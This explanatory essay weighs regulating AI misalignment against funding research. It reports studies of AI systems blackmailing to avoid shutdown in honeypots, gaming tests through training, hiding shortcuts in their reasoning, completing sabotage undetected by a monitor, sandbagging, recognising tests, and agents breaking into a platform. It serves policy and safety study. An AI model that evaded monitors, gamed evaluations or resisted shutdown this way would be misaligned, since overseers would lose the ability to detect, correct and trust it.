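# Whether AI misalignment belongs in regulation or in research funding

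## What misalignment is and how a government can respond to it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. A mild example is a chatbot that flatters its users. In the scenarios that worry researchers most, a system conceals its actions or resists shutdown. Governments can regulate the companies building AI, fund research, or leave the problem to those companies. Much of the current debate is about whether regulation or research should come first. One camp favors starting with research because it thinks scientists understand misalignment too poorly for lawmakers to write sound rules. The other fears that without rules, nobody will be obliged to act on what researchers find.

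### How a system comes to be misaligned

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model produces outputs, a training process scores them, and many small adjustments make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and where the two differ, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant and scores it on the share of complaints it marks as resolved. The assistant can raise its score by solving customers' problems, but also by closing complaints early or sending replies so tiresome that customers give up. Nobody at the company asked for these shortcuts, and no outsider tampered with the system. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),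 a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a similar experiment. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

Misalignment can result from a poorly chosen score, but a model can also draw the wrong general lesson from a good one. The report describes another experiment, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent that had learned to seek the coin would have earned the same score in training as one that had learned to seek the spot, so the researchers could tell them apart only by changing the test.

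### Misuse, mistakes and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes it from misalignment by which actor, if any, has bad intent. A hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A model that gives its overseers a confident, persuasive answer is misaligned if its training has equipped it to recognise that the answer is wrong. The paper treats ordinary mistakes as a separate category, with the example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Standard safety engineering, such as testing and gradual roll-out, works well against mistakes because nothing in the system is working against the engineers. A fourth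 category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Sources draw these boundaries differently. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for harm that the system causes "knowingly", a word they use broadly enough to cover even a bias that the model has picked up like an instinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and counts a system as misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society, depending on the context. The choice of definition would matter to anyone drafting a law. For example, a companion chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible does exactly what its developer intended, though society may well object to it. By the narrower and more common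 standard of the developer's intention, it is a harmful product but not a misaligned one.

Progress against misalignment can make misuse easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system is also more useful to a malicious user, and the paper argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A law against misuse therefore cannot replace a law about misalignment. Misuse is also easier to legislate against, because every case involves a person whom a court can punish. When a misaligned system does harm, the law can reach only its developer and whoever put it to use, both of whom may have meant no harm.

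Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment makes it more likely, but the two are separate. The customer-service assistant that games its score is misaligned, but its operators can still switch it off. Loss of control could also occur without misalignment, if a person deliberately instructed a system to undermine human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could cause people to lose control even if no AI system gained any. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, finds the term in a California statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but criticises policymakers for having no shared understanding of what it means.

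### The instruments

A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by a penalty or a court order. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) divides such rules into substantive and process rules, using food regulation as a comparison. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule because it limits what a producer may do, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule because it governs how the producer operates. In AI, a substantive rule limits what a developer may build, release or do with a system, and a process rule requires the developer to document, assess or report its work, or to admit auditors.

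In the United States, substantive rules for the most capable models are still mostly proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government safety standards, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

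Process rules are further along. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the law leaves it to these companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common ground among the three states.

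Liability makes somebody pay for harm after it happens. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which comes close to a legal description of harm from misalignment.

Voluntary commitments can look much like process rules on paper. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The firms have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI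 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A state could write the same duties into a statute almost word for word. The difference would show only when a firm missed a date, because breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal.

The remaining instruments support alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue intended aims and on checking whether they do. Governments can fund this work through grants. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include public bodies, charities and companies, among them the AI developer Anthropic. The fund has announced its first 60 grants, and total support is £27 million. Governments can also employ scientists directly, in public institutes that test models and advise ministers.

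Developers do a large share of the research themselves. Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind has two lines of defence. First, researchers try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge outputs they could not easily judge alone. Second, in case that fails, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal workings what it has learned and why it acts as it does, supports both.

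| Instrument | Who acts | Who pays | What happens if nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive rule | Lawmakers set a limit, a regulator enforces it | The developer, through compliance and delayed products; taxpayers, for the regulator | The regulator can seek a penalty or stop a release |
| Process rule | The developer documents and reports, an agency or auditor checks | Mostly the developer | The developer faces a penalty even if no harm has followed |
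| Liability | An injured party sues, a court decides | The developer or its insurer, if the claim succeeds | The injured party bears the loss |
| Research grants | Funders choose projects, scientists carry them out | Taxpayers, charities and companies | Knowledge grows more slowly, and no developer has breached a duty |
| Public institutes | Government scientists test and advise | Taxpayers | Ministers may face criticism; developers owe nothing unless a statute says so |
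| Developers' own research | Company staff | The company | The company answers to its own board and investors |

### Crowding out or division of labour

Crowding out occurs when one risk takes policy attention or resources away from another. American lawmakers have been busy with AI risks besides misalignment. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in the state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office must also divide limited resources among several kinds of risk.

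Some argue that other AI harms crowd misalignment out of legislation. On this view, legislatures act on deepfakes and biased hiring software because these have victims who can testify and voters who are angry. Misalignment has had few of either, so legislatures pass it over. Its absence from binding rules therefore reflects where their attention went, not a considered judgement about the risk.

On the opposing view, the same absence reflects a division of labour between lawmakers, scientists and companies. Lawmakers can regulate a harm once somebody can define it, test for it and name a remedy. Scientists can't yet do much of this for misalignment, so, the argument goes, the government should pay them to find out and let the companies, which have the models, work on the problem in the meantime. Sam Hammond made the core of this argument in Politico Magazine in May 2023, writing that alignment,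 unlike fairness or job loss, has no obvious policy solution, and that perhaps the most important thing government can do about AI is to fund research on the scale the problem deserves.

Critics of the division of labour accept that research is necessary, but they object that the arrangement assigns people to look for misalignment without requiring anyone to act on what they find. They want accountability, which means that a named party has a duty to explain, correct and pay for failures, and that someone else has the power to enforce that duty. Without it, a scientist with a grant can publish an alarming result and the developer can release the model anyway.

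Both sides tend to overstate how absent misalignment is from regulation. California's law and the European code already address loss of control. Substantive rules are much scarcer, and as late as December 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that no US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. Crowding out and a division of labour would both produce a short list of statutes, so the list can't settle which explanation is right. Better evidence would be whether anyone ever assigned the scientific half of the work and funded it properly. If misalignment research is also badly underfunded, "neglect" is a more accurate description than "division of labour".

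One person can hold both views. In a follow-up to the essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Hammond worried that civilisation might end because people had been more focused on algorithmic bias and music royalties than on superintelligence, which is a complaint about crowding out. His remedy was a huge research project outside the usual regulatory process.

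### Funding and regulating at once

A government can combine regulation with research funding. Hammond's proposed project went beyond grants. It would have compelled the leading companies to cooperate on safety research, required developers of moderately risky models to disclose their plans and submit to outside audits, and confined the riskiest training to secure government data centres. He also granted that some regulation of AI was "surely necessary". Shah and colleagues, who work at an AI developer, call technical work "only half of the picture" and want effective governance to complement it, partly so that competition does not lower safety standards.

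Rules can also support research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Singer and colleagues present California's law as an attempt to ease the dilemma, because the disclosures it requires become evidence for later policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* likewise treats thin evidence as a reason to adopt process rules, even where it may justify delaying substantive ones. Research can in turn improve rules. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but still counts continued research as part of the foundation of AI governance, because better measurement guards against both overreaction and inaction.

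A government that doubles its grants for alignment research still has to decide what to make binding now. It could start by requiring reports of incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. It could make the promised audits a legal requirement. Or it could take the power to stop a model's release, even before scientists agree on what a model would have to do to pass.

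## The argument that misalignment is not ready for binding rules

People who would wait for the science say a binding rule needs five things: a defined object, a test, a threshold, a known remedy and a regulator able to enforce it. Drink-driving law has all five. It concerns alcohol in a driver's blood, which a breath test can detect, and it sets a legal limit. Drivers know how to comply, and the police can stop those who don't.

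A law against releasing misaligned models would lack most of these. Experts disagree about whose intentions define misalignment. Tests exist, but some models can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Every model departs a little from its developer's intentions, if only by flattering people, so lawmakers would have to decide how much to allow. Developers can often train away a bad behaviour in the situations they check, but they can't be sure it is gone in others. A regulator would also need expert staff and access to the models, but the companies employ most of the experts and control most of the access.

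Proponents of this argument say that passing the law anyway would do harm. A statute that prescribed today's tests would keep companies running them after researchers had found better ones. Companies would learn to produce documents that satisfy an inspector, whether or not their models became safer. And if the law punished developers for releasing a model they knew to be misaligned, the easiest way to comply would be to avoid checking for misalignment. They conclude that research should come first, and that rules should follow once scientists have supplied the missing parts.

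Politicians, an investor and several groups of academics have each made parts of this argument, mostly about AI risk in general. They disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

### Sunak and Newsom

On 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the country would not "rush to regulate". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) explained that his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and that he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He described loss of control as an extreme and very unlikely possibility that people need not lose sleep over but leaders should take seriously.

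Sunak wanted the state to check the companies' models, through a £100 million taskforce and a new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. He said the companies were competing to build the best models fastest and should not be "marking their own homework". But the plan relied on access that companies had granted voluntarily, and Sunak did not say what would happen if the institute found a dangerous model and its developer released it anyway.

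Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the premise "overly bleak" in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), saying it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and what it does. Lawmakers also don't usually need to fully understand what they regulate. Regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody has fully explained, because trials can show whether they work. If misalignment is harder to regulate than medicine, that is because it has no equivalent of a clinical trial.

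California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

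In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, wherever people used it. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems but did not define the phrase.

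The veto is weak support for waiting, because Newsom wrote in the same message that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". Senate Bill 53, which the state passed a year later, also covers only frontier developers but imposes lighter duties than the vetoed bill. This suggests that a rough threshold is easier to accept when the duties it triggers are lighter.

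### How much evidence is enough

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning a new class of risk that existing computer systems don't pose and that calls for a different kind of policy. In his view, internet worms were once such a risk, but AI has not yet produced one. Some people called OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but he argues that far more powerful models had since barely affected security threats and that deepfakes had not skewed the 2024 presidential election.

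Andreessen Horowitz has also argued for regulating harmful uses of AI rather than its development. In the firm's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, Casado and two colleagues contend that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. The firm invests in AI companies and stands to gain if lawmakers agree, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

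Casado's examples all concern misuse, and his test suits misuse better than misalignment. An investigator can ask how much a chatbot helps a would-be attacker who already has a search engine. Misalignment has no such baseline, because a spreadsheet may contain errors but doesn't conceal its actions from the accountant. If an AI system does, nearly all of that risk is new. Regulating use also works poorly when no user chose the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in OpenAI's own test. Casado's evidence is also old, since it predates those agents.

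In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford also recommend studying marginal risk, but they draw a different conclusion. They want "a high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". They do not define that phrase, but they wrote during the dispute over Senate Bill 1047 and warned against significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks. They also observed that American and European policies singled out models by the computing power used to train them, with "no solid evidence" for the thresholds they chose.

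Casado sees missing evidence as a reason to leave the law as it is, whereas Bommasani and colleagues want to gather more evidence, with the law's help if necessary. They favour transparency requirements for advanced models, suggest a registry of capable ones, and want a system for reporting harm after release. They also expected much riskier models in the near future and called for early warning "as soon as possible". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes both texts as examples of the same movement, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found that such calls commonly imply that governments should not address catastrophic risks until they have learned more. That describes Casado's position fairly but omits the measures the academics want in the meantime.

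A high standard of evidence can also mean different things depending on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail, as well as harm that has already happened. A lawmaker who accepts only observed harm would have to wait until a misaligned system causes some, but one who also accepts experiments could act sooner if the experiments are sound.

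### Risks that nobody can put a number on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to a particular kind of evidence. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) concerns estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such a number:

- Past cases. Insurers price car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no record exists of events like extinction by AI.
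- A reliable theory. Physics helps scientists estimate the danger from asteroids. Nothing comparable predicts technological progress or how people will govern it.
- A forecaster's judgement. Without past cases or a theory, the authors argue, this amounts to a guess.

They illustrate the last point with a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent several months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

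Track records can't show whose forecasts of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate the danger of one-in-a-million events, yet under a common scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

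They conclude that restricting AI development on the strength of these numbers would be illegitimate, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess does not provide one. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and argue that governments should instead choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Yet they also say that restricting development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That prediction faces much the same uncertainty, and they leave its defense to later work.

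The essay is persuasive about extinction forecasts, but a rule on misalignment need not depend on one. Researchers can observe a model deceiving its overseers in an experiment, and investigators can examine an incident, without estimating the probability of extinction. The argument counts against a ban based only on a forecast, but it has little bearing on a duty to report what a model has already done.

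In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extraordinary interventions need a stronger justification. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harm that is anticipated but not yet seen, burdens parties who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. They prefer to build resilience, for instance by helping to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

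Their concern about burdening the wrong party depends heavily on the harm coming from misuse. A company that makes a useful tool can fairly complain if the state restricts it because of somebody else's crime. Because the company trained the tool, it has less reason to complain about restrictions when the tool behaves in ways nobody asked for. A law on misalignment could still be extraordinary in the other two respects, particularly if a president imposed it by emergency decree. The authors say that they and their opponents both support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

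### Koonin's three constraints

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US under secretary for science, makes an argument that would hold even if the science were much better. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. He gives three reasons for doubting that they can restrain the development of ever more capable systems.

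He calls the first the verification problem. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, as well as enrichment plants and reactors that inspectors can visit and satellites can see. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. AI leaves even fewer traces, so an international inspectorate would have very little to inspect. Its chips are on general sale, its methods are public, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy in seconds. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

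The self-interest problem is that countries may break an agreement after they sign it. Koonin points to climate treaties, whose signatories have missed targets or withdrawn when the costs became clear. AI could bring military as well as economic power, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. He expects democracies to comply openly and authoritarian states to comply only when it suits them, so the agreement would in effect bind only the democracies.

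Giving up nuclear weapons changes daily life little in most countries, but restraining AI could mean slower drug discovery, worse diagnosis and lower productivity. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reason to object, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long.

These constraints apply unevenly to misalignment. Verification is a serious problem for a treaty, but a domestic law only needs to reach the companies in its territory. Koonin notes that a few private companies dominate frontier development, but argues that a laboratory could move abroad or publish its models if it found supervision intolerable. That possibility may limit how much a government can demand, but it gives little reason to think a company would move abroad to avoid keeping records.

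Countries may even have a selfish reason to control misalignment to some degree, because a powerful system gives a country an advantage only if it does what that country wants. A government could therefore want its own developers to solve the problem whatever its rivals do, although competition might still lead it to accept a hurried solution. A rule that halts development restricts beneficial applications the most, while one that requires incident reports restricts them much less.

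Koonin's recommendations reflect this difference. He rejects safety tests as a condition of release because the risks are too broad, the models are too flexible and the technology changes too fast. But he would require frontier laboratories operating in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations, incidents and red-team findings (the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A designated government body would have confidential access to these records. He also sees merit in continuous supervision like that of bank examiners, including "the ability to require mitigations before problems become public crises". That power goes beyond record-keeping and comes close to a substantive rule.

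He cautions that such duties would do nothing about developers abroad and could decay into "compliance theater", with companies producing documents that protect nobody. He also recommends public money for interpretability, which might make future oversight easier. Better science would make a model's behavior easier to predict, but it would not remove national rivalry or the demand for AI's benefits. Koonin's arguments from rivalry and demand oppose any restraint on development, and waiting for research would not change them.

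### Whether agencies could carry out the rules

A regulation with a sound purpose may still fail to reduce the harm it targets, or it may conflict with other things that society values. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "alignment problem" of regulation and examines it in four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Scholars at Stanford and elsewhere did the work, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) is a short brief on it.

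They ask whether the technology needed to comply exists and whether an agency could run the scheme. Every proposal has trouble on both counts.

| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need the expertise to identify and verify what matters | It may be ineffective or burden some companies disproportionately |
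| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Agencies face large volumes, evasion and problems of coordination | It may undermine independent evaluation |
| Licensing | Standards that suit every application are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement are difficult | It may protect established companies from competition |
| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria can be hard to find | Auditors must remain independent | It is expensive |

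Guha and colleagues compare the alarm about AI with fears in 2010 that amateurs would soon engineer deadly viruses at home. Those fears had not come true by the time they wrote. They also found that Wikipedia offered pointers towards a pandemic pathogen similar to the ones students had obtained from chatbots. That comparison used 2023 models, so it is a poor guide to current ones. Their more durable point is that, before choosing a rule, lawmakers should show that companies can comply with it and that compliance would reduce the harm.

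Of the four proposals, the Stanford brief is most critical of licensing, which would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluating models before release, and could take years to establish. It is much more favourable to adverse event reporting and to outside audits under government oversight, because these let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without many more staff. Bommasani and co-authors are thus sceptical of hurried regulation but see some rules as a way to learn.

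### The federal position

The US federal government has also avoided binding rules on frontier developers, though not mainly because of scientific uncertainty. As Koonin recounts, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. An executive order in December 2025 sought to pre-empt state AI regulation, and a legislative framework in March 2026 urged Congress to set a uniform national standard.

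On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The White House had called off a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would harm American competitiveness, then cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order is voluntary on its face, and under one section it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

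The review measures models' cyber capabilities, not misalignment. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for these capabilities and to set the level at which a model qualifies for review. A model that deceived its operators but had weak cyber capabilities could fall below that level. The order does show that a government can quickly commission a test and a threshold for a narrow capability, but outsiders can't judge the quality of either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed what it might cover.

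Several critics doubt that the system is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions, including one by the Commerce Department ten days after the order, together amount to licensing. Tillipman (2026) points out that the government can also impose requirements through its purchasing, since companies that want federal contracts must accept their terms. If these critics are right, developers already need something like a licence, but without published standards for obtaining one. The September accord is voluntary, so it added no legal duties.

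### Which rules the argument rules out

Most of these writers support some binding duties. Newsom wanted safety protocols, Bommasani and colleagues wanted transparency, and Koonin wants records open to the state. Only Casado argues for leaving existing regulation unchanged until the evidence improves, and Sunak offered public testing in place of new law. Comparing a substantive rule with a process rule helps show where the readiness argument applies. A substantive rule might ban the release of models that conceal their actions from their operators, while a process rule might require developers to report any such concealment.

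The lack of a reliable test is a serious problem for the ban. A regulator might approve a deceptive model because it behaved well during testing, or block a safe one because an experiment was badly designed. The reporting duty can work with imperfect tests because the developer only has to disclose what it found and how. It will miss whatever the developer fails to notice, but it does not certify that any model is safe. Audits fall between the two, because without a scientific standard an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures made the model safe.

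Definitions also matter less for reporting than for the ban, which needs a definition that can settle whether a whole model is acceptable. A reporting duty can list events that investigators can recognise, such as a model disabling its monitoring software or entering a computer system without permission. Some of these will turn out to be ordinary mistakes, which an agency can identify afterwards, though this takes staff time.

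A reporting law must also specify which developers it covers, and computing power may be as poor a guide there as in a ban. But a company wrongly covered by a reporting law only files unnecessary reports, while under a ban it may lose a product.

The lack of a remedy is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a developer can always comply with a ban by not releasing the model. If nobody knows how to correct the fault, the ban becomes an expensive moratorium. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is, so the dispute is again about the quality of the evidence.

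Every rule needs a capable regulator, even a rule that only requires companies to submit documents. Somebody has to read them, spot what is missing and penalise a company that lies. A government has to hire and train that regulator, because alignment research will not supply one. This work could start while the scientific questions remain open.

Each kind of rule carries some of the predicted side effects. The risk of freezing poor methods into law comes mostly from detailed technical standards, and lawmakers can reduce it by letting an agency revise them. Process rules are more likely to produce empty paperwork, so their supporters can't defend them as harmless. Either kind could discourage companies from looking for misalignment, because a company may fear the publicity from a report as much as a fine. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to search for misalignment and by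 punishing concealment more severely than discovery. They would still need some idea of what a competent search involves, so even a modest process rule depends in part on how good the tests are.

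## Whether misalignment can be tested well enough to write a rule

The best argument for delaying a binding rule is that nobody has a reliable test for misalignment. To run one, a regulator would choose situations to put a model in, observe what it does, decide how much bad behaviour to tolerate, and infer from the result how the model will behave in ordinary use. Car crash tests follow the same pattern, and they work because a car doesn't change its behaviour when it is tested and because engineers know a good deal about how test conditions compare with real roads. An advanced AI model might recognise a test and behave differently, and a regulator can't count on knowing how test conditions compare with ordinary use.

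### Choosing the situations

Testers can't wait for a model to do serious harm, so they invent situations, called honeypots, that give it a motive and an opportunity. In one Anthropic honeypot, a model handling a company's email reads that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. It can blackmail him or let the shutdown go ahead. Other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

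Small details of a test can change its result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one sabotage honeypot when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A regulator drafting a test would probably not think to specify the AI's name.

A bigger problem is that developers can train a model to pass the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their honeypots and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refused to misbehave. Its average misbehaviour rate on three honeypots fell from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

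Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a regulator who saw only the test scores would wrongly think Anthropic had almost solved the problem. The researchers warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never blackmails anyone in the honeypot, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

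In another method, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model matched the best honeypot score with about 1/28 as much training text and did better on a broader audit. A good score therefore means more when the developer has not trained on anything like the test.

A regulator could keep its test secret for this reason, but a company would then have to meet a standard it could not read. Publishing even a description of the test may distort its results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

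### Observing what the model does

A model's actions often leave its aims unclear. In a post about models that covertly sabotaged AI research, Anthropic's alignment researchers explain that a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. To tell them apart, the researchers examine what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but cautiously, because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

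Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, as Google showed by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, but a tester who searched its reasoning for talk of cheating would have found less of it and reported progress. In a comparable run without the penalty, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run and not part of any released model, so the figures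 may not apply elsewhere. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning remained useful, but finding no mention of cheating there had become weaker evidence of good behaviour.

Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such errors give a misleading picture of current models, because observers may miss bad behaviour or take it for an honest mistake. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the chain of thought.

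Models may also become more discreet for other reasons. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, researchers told models to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a weaker AI monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs, more than its predecessors did under the same conditions. Because the researchers ordered the sabotage, the test measures the models' ability to hide it, not any wish to.

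A model might also fail a test on purpose, for instance to avoid the restrictions that would follow if it proved dangerous. Researchers call this sandbagging. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, had another model flag suspicious ones for human review, and found no explicit sandbagging. But it acknowledges that this check could easily miss a subtle case if the model never mentioned what it was doing.

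### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it. In a 2025 study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal, OpenAI and Apollo Research noticed that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Recognising a test changed how often the model misbehaved.

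In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced the habit back through o3's training. They examined a stage meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests that o3 recognised as tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The model did not remark on being tested when given tests of ability, so it had not become more suspicious of everything.

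The authors also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor it. Their results from three tests show why the effect of later training is hard to interpret:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after later training | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
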